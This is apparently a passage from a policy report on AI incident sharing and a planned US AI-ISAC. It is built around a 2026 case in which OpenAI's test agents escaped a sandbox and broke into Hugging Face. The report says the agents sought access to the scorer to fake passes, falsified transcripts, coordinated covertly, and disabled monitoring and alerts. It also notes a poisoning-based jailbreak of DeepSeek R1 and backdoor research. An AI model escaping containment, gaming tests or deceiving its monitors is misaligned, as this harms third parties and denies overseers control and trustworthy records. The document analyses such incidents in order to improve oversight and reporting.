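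The administration knows that fear of legal consequences discourages reporting, and the White House AI task force discussed the problem in November. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill from the same month, is one possible model. It would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board would have no regulatory powers, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability on the basis of its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. A developer would still need to know whether a court could use the evidence it had given the board.

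## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: who held the evidence and when it was released

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had records of the agents' actions and reasoning, but its staff had not noticed that the agents were attacking another company. The two companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

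The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must attack a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to have no internet access, without the filters that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and agents stuck on these were especially likely to look for ways to cheat. The agents got out of the sandbox through an internal server that supplied them with software, and broke into Hugging Face because they expected it to hold material about the test. They took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories.

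### From the first warnings to the lawsuit

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission and leave each other messages | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning the research network; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 5 to 7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the software server, rebuilds it and resumes testing | OpenAI; the server software's maker, which learns of the flaw |
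| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents breaking into its own research computers | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and find the link | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
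| 29 July to 16 August | Outside researchers spend six days at OpenAI | The researchers, within an agreed scope |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the researchers publish separate reports | The public |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | The public |

OpenAI told the maker of the server software about the flaw on 6 July, the day after it found the takeover. It apparently had no similar routine for reporting what the agents had been doing. Its incident response leaders did not yet understand why the messages the agents were leaving each other mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem, but the agents soon found another way to communicate.

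Hugging Face's announcement did not alert OpenAI either. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while investigating the previous day's alert on its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. It asked for help revoking them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's software server and the account the agents had used to store the files.

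In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was misleading, because the internal alert concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own computers. OT-ISAC, which shares warnings among operators of industrial systems, then told its members that both companies had detected and contained the activity, but added that nobody had fully validated the details. An ISAC that has only the companies' public statements can do little more than repeat them with that caveat.

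It is less clear when the government learned of the attack. Hugging Face did not name the law enforcement agencies it had contacted. According to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*, a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed. On 23 July The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had notified federal cyber security agencies, and the FBI declined to comment. OpenAI's technical report gives no date for any notice to government.

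### Which records each company had

| Evidence | Holder | When others saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts, including their reasoning | OpenAI | Outside researchers from 29 July; the public saw extracts on 26 August |
| More than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged | OpenAI | The same |
| Network, login and system logs from the research computers | OpenAI | The public saw a summary on 26 August |
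| A log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder | Hugging Face | The public saw a summary on 16 July and a fuller timeline later |
| Traces at outside services the agents used | The services and their customers; OpenAI preserved some files | OpenAI began describing these on 28 July |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed the attack in hours by having AI models read its own log. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines, so it didn't have to send the log, which contained stolen credentials, outside the company. A shared centre would need to prepare for this in advance, either by setting up its own models or by getting developers to agree to lift those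 safeguards for its analysts.

Hugging Face could not tell from its records which model had attacked it. Only OpenAI had the complete transcripts, its instructions to the agents, the test settings and the models' training history. Without these, an investigator has to guess at the agents' motive. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI said the same in its first announcement.

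The transcripts support a somewhat different account. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. They used an AI model to classify the agents' motives and did not check the results in detail. The model classified 97 agents as wanting information about how the test was scored, or access to the scorer, and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so they wanted to learn how to fake a pass. If these classifications are roughly right, moving the solutions to a safer place would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

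### What METR could see and publish

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 of free access to its models. OpenAI gave them a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

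OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own computers. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. METR has argued elsewhere that investigators should also trace such behaviour back to a model's training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. This investigation did not cover training, so the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

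The first set of transcripts was also too small. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers noted the gaps, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates. The researchers substantially revised their findings after each return visit. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but another company could have stopped after the first two days, and investigators who depend on the holder of the evidence to select it may never learn what is missing.

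OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed the public version to include 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The researchers wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. They also admitted that some of their editing decisions were influenced by a worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their conclusions, which are easier to trust because they disclosed this. But a permanent investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about whether developers would invite outsiders in again.

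Whether the records were accurate is a harder question. Some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All of these were small, obvious trials, but the researchers might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

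OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. A custodian could avoid some of these doubts by receiving a copy of each log entry as the system writes it, storing it where the agents cannot reach it, and analysing it with a different developer's model.

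### Other developers, and what the counts measure

In the weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Both disclosures came by 26 August, no more than about five weeks after OpenAI's. How late they were depends on when the break-ins happened and when each company found out, but Axios' sentence about them gives neither date and does not mention whether an outsider noticed first.

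The timing suggests that the Hugging Face attack prompted the disclosures. The companies may have searched their old logs and found incidents they had missed, or they may have already known about them and decided that staying silent had become riskier. A shared centre would want every report to state when the event happened, when it was discovered and who discovered it, so that the centre could distinguish a monitoring failure from a decision not to report.

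A count of AI incidents also means little without a definition of an incident. This attack was one incident, but accounts of it include figures in the tens of thousands. Hugging Face used "tens of thousands" for the intruder's automated actions, and Wijk and colleagues used it for the agents that OpenAI launched in the test. About 1,200 of those agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

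The number of separate incidents on record is much smaller. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks on other organisations. If OpenAI or anyone else were reviewing tens of thousands of flagged transcripts, that total would count flags rather than incidents, and most of the flags could be false alarms or duplicate records of the same event.

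### Why disclosure carries legal risk

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay penalties. No court has ruled on the claims.

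OpenAI's own disclosures have probably made the state's case easier to bring. In its August report, the company acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta also cites two later OpenAI reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The first, in October, said that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and the second covered the difficulty of supervising more capable models. OpenAI also gave the attorney general's office the information behind the "80 known incidents" in Bonta's statement.

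OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The reply has some merit, because a company that had looked less carefully or published less would have given the state less to quote. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act would not have helped OpenAI much, since the state is suing over how the company ran its tests and what it told the public.

The financial penalty is hard to estimate. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. If it counted every customer OpenAI allegedly misled, the total could be far larger. A court order restricting how OpenAI trains and tests models might cost it more than either.

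Staying silent would also have been risky for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and the attorney general's office could demand records, as it did by subpoena in October. The state also complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency has hidden the full extent of its violations. In a separate case, British Columbia has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

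The legal risk therefore most discourages developers from reporting near misses, where an agent escaped but harmed nobody, because a frank report may be what makes a lawsuit possible. If a victim has already gone public, the developer gains little by keeping quiet. A shared centre would need the near-miss reports most and be least likely to get them. A law could protect the report itself while still letting the state sue over the underlying conduct using evidence it obtained elsewhere.

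Poor information also leads to mistakes in official documents. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes 15 states' demands and says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI had used that model only internally and never intended to release it.

### What sensors, agent logs or a reporting duty might have revealed

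The published dates allow a rough estimate of how much earlier other arrangements would have exposed the attack. Everything in this part is inference made in hindsight.

**Network sensors** would probably have been most useful for matching the two companies' evidence. A sensor like Albert, which compares traffic with a list of known threats, would probably have missed the escape, because the agents used ordinary public websites and Hugging Face itself. But a centre that held connection records from both companies might have spotted OpenAI's server in Hugging Face's traffic between 11 and 13 July. The agents sent much of their traffic through outside services, which would have made the match harder.

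The centre might not have needed sensors for this. If Hugging Face had sent other AI companies the server name and storage account when it announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI would probably have recognised its own server within a day. Hugging Face may not have found the name by then. If it had and had shared it, OpenAI could have stopped its tests before 19 July, when agents used keys left over from the earlier activity to regain control of the software server. That day OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool's sensors, and responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37.

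OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged the agents on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but its staff let the test continue, so better detection alone would not have been enough. An outside analyst who phoned about the alert would have heard that it came from a hacking test, which was true and sounded reassuring. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A shared centre would need a similar rule in its contracts, because its analysts would know even less than a member's own staff about which experiments were under way.

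**Agent-log monitoring** would have revealed the most. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, which means by early on 10 July. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI was judging its own system against an attack it had already studied, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Useful evidence appeared in the logs even earlier, on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking other agents to upload a file it needed, although an analyst could easily have dismissed that note as harmless.

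Customer privacy would be less of an obstacle here than with transcripts from public products, because these were internal tests. Trade secrets would be a bigger obstacle, since OpenAI redacted details such as how much computing effort it allowed the agents. If the developer searched its own logs and copied each severe alert to the centre, an agent that disabled the internal alarm would not necessarily have stopped alerts from reaching the centre.

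**A reporting duty** would have depended on what counted as an incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the laws in California, New York and Illinois may not have required OpenAI to report even the attack. Three of the four categories in those laws require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. They wrote in July, before METR's researchers reported that agents had falsified transcripts. That finding strengthens the case that there was deception but does not settle whether it materially increased catastrophic risk.

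A reporting duty that covered near misses would have applied by 5 July, when OpenAI found that its agents had taken over the software server. Secrets first leaked from Hugging Face's systems six days later, so a deadline longer than that would have been too late to prevent the attack. Even a prompt report might have described only a server flaw that OpenAI believed it had fixed. After 20 July, the duty would have saved little time on this incident, because OpenAI disclosed it publicly the next day. The duty could have mattered more for the other cases in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, especially those with no victim to disclose them.

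## The planned US centre for AI security information (AI-ISAC)

The AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) is a planned US body through which AI companies, infrastructure operators and officials would exchange warnings about attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them. The Trump administration proposed it in July 2025. By early December 2026 it had not announced a launch, as far as public reports show. Several outside groups have published designs. They disagree about who should join and how much secret intelligence members should receive, but none proposes putting sensors on members' networks.

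### From a playbook to a draft memo

On 14 January 2025, six days before President Trump's second term began, CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI security. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the playbook is for organisations that develop, provide or adopt AI. They can voluntarily share information through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with private companies.

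According to CyberScoop, the playbook includes instructions for reporting newly found vulnerabilities and a checklist for sharing incident details. A company would explain, for example, how it found the problem and which AI systems were affected. CISA collects the reports at a central hub and may then notify other organisations at risk, publish an advisory or work with partners to disrupt the attacker. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that organisations are supposed to build these steps into their existing practices, so the playbook does not require a new institution.

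The playbook's arrangement is closer to a clearinghouse than to an ISAC. Companies report to CISA, a government agency, which decides what others need to know. Two developers could each report the same attacker and never learn of the other's report. An ISAC normally lets members exchange information directly and gives them some say over the rules. The playbook also covers only cyber security, so an incident in which a model deceived its testers without attacking anything would mostly fall outside it.

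The AI-ISAC first appeared in the administration's AI Action Plan, according to SC Media's *Trump's AI Action Plan pairs security push with regulatory rollback*. The plan puts the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in charge, working with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Cybersecurity Dive points out that this would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. This makes sense because if a bank, a hospital and a water company all use the same model, a flaw in it affects three sectors, and each sector's ISAC may notice only its own part of the problem.

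Little had happened in public by 3 February 2026, when Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cyber security, spoke to reporters. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Andersen said that a "pre-decisional memo" with a couple of options was still moving through government and that he knew of no timeline. More than six months after the Action Plan, officials were still looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership.

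Since then the administration has set up ANCHOR-CI, the Treasury's clearinghouse Gold Eagle and a White House task force on AI. Each could do some of the work intended for the AI-ISAC, so the delay has made the original plan harder to justify.

### Who would be allowed in

Under the Action Plan, the AI-ISAC would promote information sharing "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". *AI Integrity* takes this to mean a centre for companies that use AI, which would leave out the companies that build the most capable models. The wording allows that reading, but officials seem to intend a wider membership. Andersen spoke in February of supporting the AI industry, and Cybersecurity Dive expected AI companies to exchange information through the centre and brief the government on their findings.

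*AI Integrity* proposes 13 members:

- five frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI
- four data centre operators: Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, through their cloud businesses
- four government bodies: the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence

The agencies would send AI companies profiles of attackers, details of undisclosed flaws in the software the companies rely on, and alerts about operations in progress. The companies would report incidents, new attack techniques, and early signs of a coordinated campaign to the agencies.

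A short list makes it easier to protect secrets, but it reduces what the centre can learn. Google appears on the list twice, so there are only eight separate companies. If each had a 10% chance of spotting a given campaign, and the earlier formula's assumptions held, the centre would have a 57% chance of hearing about it. With 20 companies, the chance would be 88%.

The paper's own opening scenario supports wider membership. In 2028, Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of a popular coding agent, which then writes subtle security flaws into American software. When the developer finds out nine months later, banks, government agencies and defence contractors have to treat every system updated in that time as compromised. The banks and contractors might have been the first to notice that their new code contained unusually similar flaws, but they would not belong to the centre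 and would have had no direct way to report it.

Both *AI Integrity*'s design and a narrow reading of the Action Plan could also have excluded Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. The company is not on the paper's list, and it does not fit neatly into a traditional infrastructure sector.

The paper limits its recommendations to frontier systems to spare smaller developers the cost of complying with security rules. That is a reasonable basis for limiting compulsory standards, but a weaker one for excluding anyone from a voluntary centre, since a company that finds membership too expensive can choose not to join.

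**Open-weight developers** would have less to contribute on misuse. Once a company has released a model's weights, it can't see how others use their copies or recall them, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can see suspicious queries and tighten its safeguards the same day. An open-weight developer could still report attempts to poison its training data, and it would benefit from other developers' warnings. The administration apparently has no objection in principle to including such companies, because Gold Eagle includes developers of open-source models, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. The people running copies of an open model have to apply any fix themselves, so a useful warning would have to reach them too, perhaps through the platforms that host the models.

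**Foreign firms** pose a secrecy problem if members are to receive US intelligence, so it makes sense that every company on *AI Integrity*'s list is American-owned. But one of the paper's examples of a real attack involves a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained R1 on the text, which gave users a way around the model's safeguards.

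American companies train on public code as well. The paper also cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A list of the malicious files could therefore help every developer, wherever the first victim was. A US centre is unlikely to admit a Chinese company, but it could accept reports from non-members and publish some warnings for everyone. Companies in allied countries could join for unclassified information only. Even the American members would need some arrangement like this, since Google DeepMind is based in London and many of its staff presumably cannot get US security clearances.

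**Small deployers**, such as a school district with an AI tutor, have little to report but may be badly affected by a flaw. Fees might deter them from joining, as at MS-ISAC. Direct membership may also not suit them, because most warnings about model weights or training data would be irrelevant. The AI centre could instead send its warnings to the existing ISACs, which know what systems their members use and could pass on the few warnings that apply. This would also fit the Action Plan's wording better than a centre with thousands of small members.

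### How much the centre would see

The most conventional design comes from *AI Security Priorities*. Gekker and colleagues chose their priorities by interviewing senior experts and then holding a workshop where 14 participants refined and scored the most promising areas. Seven more experts judged how difficult each area would be in practice. The cost-effectiveness score combined an area's importance with the effort it would take and how much others were already doing about it. Information sharing came second for importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness. Playbooks for responding to AI incidents came third for cost-effectiveness, although they were not in the top ten for importance.

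Small differences in rank mean little with only 14 scorers, because one person changing a score by two points moves the average by about 0.14. The participants also ranked a broad goal, and individual specialists wrote the detailed proposals afterwards. The result is decent evidence that experts want more sharing, but it does not show that they agree on what kind of centre to build.

Gekker and colleagues favour one dedicated body, an ISAC or an equivalent, for AI developers, major deployers and government. It would collect reports of incidents, near misses, vulnerabilities and lessons from past responses. Members would have different tiers of access. After a theft of model weights, for example, the centre's analysts might see the victim's logs, other developers might see only the thief's technique, and companies that use the model might get a short warning. Members would pay fees and might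 have to report incidents to keep their benefits. That condition would put more pressure on them to report than a purely voluntary scheme, without requiring a new law.

Under the proposal, the centre would also perform "fusion" functions, combining evidence from several organisations during an incident. Analysts from different companies could compare what they see and follow a response plan they had agreed in advance. The centre would favour speed over completeness, because models change so quickly that a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months.

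Government partners would not directly receive proprietary details of members' models. Companies' lawyers would welcome this limit, but it could seriously weaken an investigation. In the Hugging Face case, the best evidence of why the agents acted as they did was in OpenAI's own transcripts.

#### A classified exchange

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thinks an ordinary ISAC would not be enough for the most dangerous kinds of misuse. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where cleared company staff and intelligence officials would share classified information, giving priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The companies would get intelligence about what hostile groups are trying to do, and in return would promptly report suspicious behaviour by users, with sensitive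 details removed.

Sharing information could help intelligence agencies and AI developers spot threats that neither could identify alone. An intelligence agency might know that a foreign weapons programme is trying to master a particular laboratory technique, but not which AI accounts its scientists use. A developer might notice several accounts asking about the technique and see nothing unusual. If the agency could tell the developer what to look for, the developer could search its records, improve its filters and report what it found. The centre could then check whether the same people had tried other companies' models.

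However, the engineers who build the filters may not have clearances. CRISP partly avoids the same problem by sending utilities unclassified alerts. This approach is harder with a filter for dangerous questions, because an outsider who tested the filter carefully might work out which technique the government is worried about.

The law is another obstacle, because the 2015 Act probably does not cover requests for help with a biological weapon. Hersman recognises that existing bodies lack the legal authority for this work. A new centre would also lack that authority unless Congress or an existing statute granted it.

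Trust may be even harder to obtain. On 12 June 2026 the government made Anthropic withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of a way around their safeguards that the company described as narrow. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman reasonably argues that the episode shows why officials and companies need a permanent channel with settled procedures, so that they at least start from the same facts. But a company could also conclude that reporting a weakness might get its product shut down. Utilities have a similar worry about E-ISAC and NERC, but for an AI company the penalty could be much larger than a fine. The centre would need a firm rule about when officials may use members' reports against them.

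#### Government hackers as testers

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Nevo proposes making it possible to protect AI systems from the most capable foreign states, which is what "Security Level 5" means. The essay calls for "integrated security operations", but it does not propose a shared SOC.

Every three months, teams from the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems with the methods a hostile state would use, including undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and stolen employee credentials. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Intelligence agencies would also collect information on threats to AI systems, send companies regular and emergency reports, and speed up security clearances for key staff.

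Quarterly tests cannot replace monitoring, because an intruder who arrived the day after one test could have almost three months before the next. The tests would, however, measure the share of known intrusions that a company's defences detect, which neither MS-ISAC nor CRISP has published. If the government's hackers copied files from a model server ten times and the company noticed four, its detection rate in that test would be 40%.

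*AI Integrity* proposes a more cautious version of the same idea, starting with one or two volunteer companies and adding two or three more in the second year. From the third year, participation could become compulsory for some developers, such as those with large federal contracts. Government teams would try to break into the companies' infrastructure. Private specialists would separately try to corrupt models, but only on isolated test systems, because an attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars. The results would be classified, and the participants would share anonymised lessons. But with only one or two companies in the pilot, anyone who knew which had volunteered could easily guess which company a lesson came from.

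The two ideas are not quite independent support for government involvement, because Sella Nevo is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities* and co-wrote the earlier report from which *AI Integrity* takes its security levels.

#### What OpenAI has asked for

In April 2026 OpenAI published a cyber security plan that asked the government for a real-time coordination hub. AI companies, cloud providers and others would use it to share information about threats and put urgent protections in place, according to TechInformed. OpenAI wanted to "plug into the structures that government already uses", as a company representative put it in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, rather than create a separate system for AI. An open letter that OpenAI published in August similarly asked governments to strengthen existing channels and to pay for the defence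 of essential services that lack staff or money.

A hub would be more useful if it could act on reports as well as pass them on. If one developer found that a criminal group was using its model to attack hospitals, cloud companies could shut down the group's servers while other developers looked for its accounts. But the reported plan is mostly about people who misuse AI. Three months after OpenAI published the plan, the company's own agents attacked Hugging Face. A hub would need to tell members to report this kind of incident too, since a developer may not think of its own test as a threat to others.

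#### Reports rather than monitoring

| Design | Who would take part | What the centre would get | Would it monitor members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's 2025 playbook | AI developers, providers and adopters | Voluntary reports | No |
| AI-ISAC in the Action Plan | Infrastructure sectors; the place of AI developers is unsettled | Threat information and intelligence | Not proposed |
| *AI Integrity* | Frontier developers, data centre operators and security agencies | Incident reports, attack techniques and government intelligence | Not by the AI-ISAC; separate staged attacks |
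| Gekker and colleagues | Developers, major deployers and government | Reports of incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities | Not proposed |
| Hersman | Frontier developers and national security agencies | Reports of suspicious users and classified intelligence | Not proposed |
| IFP | AI companies and national security agencies | Threat intelligence and results of staged attacks | No continuous monitoring; quarterly tests |
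| OpenAI's April plan | AI companies, cloud providers and others | Threat information in real time | Not proposed |

All of these centres would therefore depend mainly on what companies notice and choose to report. If members shared as rarely as E-ISAC's did in 2019, a centre with eight companies would have about one contributor. Large AI developers would probably share more often than small utilities, because they have big security teams and would find it harder to hide a failure to report. But a centre that relied on reports would not have known about OpenAI's alert of 27 June unless OpenAI's staff had thought it worth mentioning, and they may not have, since they let the test continue.

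The absence of sensors is understandable, because developers are unlikely to let a centre with no staff, legal protection or track record into networks that hold their model weights. MS-ISAC also began as an exchange of information and added its Albert sensors eight years later. An AI centre could start with reports and later offer monitoring to members who volunteer, perhaps by having them send it copies of severe alerts from their own agent-monitoring systems. Its founding agreement would have to allow for this, or members would need to renegotiate it.

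### Who would run it

The Action Plan gives the lead to DHS, and CISA is the obvious DHS agency to do the work because it published the playbook, runs the JCDC and already manages eight critical infrastructure sectors. But the White House has given its newest AI security work to others. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. CISA had no visible part in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

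CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force in November. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported experts' warnings that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. Those operators already know CISA, while a task force of advisers would have to build such relationships from scratch.

CISA may not have had the staff for a larger role. In February it was trying to replace staff it had lost. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quoted Michael Daniel, cyber coordinator in the Obama White House, as saying the agency lacked the "bench strength" to take part in discussions of AI and cyber policy. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wanted to empower it to work with AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators on finding and fixing the worst vulnerabilities.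 There is some reason for caution about this, because CISA withdrew funding from MS-ISAC and had trouble keeping participants in its own indicator service.

On 12 November the task force discussed two matters that could shape the AI-ISAC. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief and the group's vice chair, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cyber security information. Members also considered how infrastructure operators could disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

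The government's statement did not say whether reporting would be voluntary or which sectors it would cover, as Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump* (2026) pointed out. It also did not explain whether the legal protection would replace the 2015 Act or add to it, and it is unclear who would receive the reports. If the AI-ISAC received compulsory reports and also ran voluntary exchanges, members might tell it only what the law required. It would be safer to send compulsory reports to a different office and give the centre a version with the companies' names removed.

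#### The September accord

The White House already has one agreement with the main developers. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on the safety of advanced AI. It asks each company for four layers of control, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, and that prevent AI systems from breaking into other systems unintentionally.
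2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reviewers' reports.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also reports that the accord is voluntary. No court can enforce it, and none of its reported terms requires a company to tell its competitors or the government about an incident. An auditor who found that agents had escaped from a test would report to the company's own board. The accord could therefore produce much of the information useful to an AI-ISAC without the centre receiving any of it.

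The signatories do agree to meet regularly to develop industry standards, and they could use those meetings to add a duty to report. They include all five developers on *AI Integrity*'s list, but only one of the four data centre operators, Google. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the event without signing. The absence of the other operators would be a serious gap, because a data centre operator may be the first to see stolen weights leave a server or an agent rent machines it should not have.

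#### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a more formal solution, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. The government would designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency for cyber threats. The new sector would join the 16 existing ones and include organisations whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems, along with the data centres and chips they need.

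Designation would largely settle the argument over the Action Plan's wording, because AI developers would then be critical infrastructure themselves. It would also give them access to federal help, often free, such as incident response and threat intelligence tailored to the sector. They could use federal systems such as Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, whose tools track devices and weaknesses on government networks. That is closer to a shared SOC than any AI-ISAC design, though a developer might accept the tools and still refuse to let CISA see the results.

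Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, argues that CISA is the best choice because AI will spread through every sector and CISA can already coordinate across departments. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, expects agencies to fight over the role, because the Treasury and Commerce departments have become more prominent in AI policy and everyone in government would have to agree on one lead agency. He saw the same problem when the space industry sought its own sector. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, thinks companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually be designated, but notes that the existing sectors work very differently from one another, so designation would not guarantee a functioning centre.

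Hayden says that ANCHOR-CI allows CISA's director to add individual companies to existing sectors. The director could therefore put a frontier developer in the information technology sector, which may be quicker than waiting for agreement on a seventeenth sector. However, Edwards notes that DHS initially authorised ANCHOR-CI for only two years. It is also a framework for giving advice, so it could help bring the right companies together, but another organisation would have to store the data and employ the analysts.

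### Duplication, silence and legal protection

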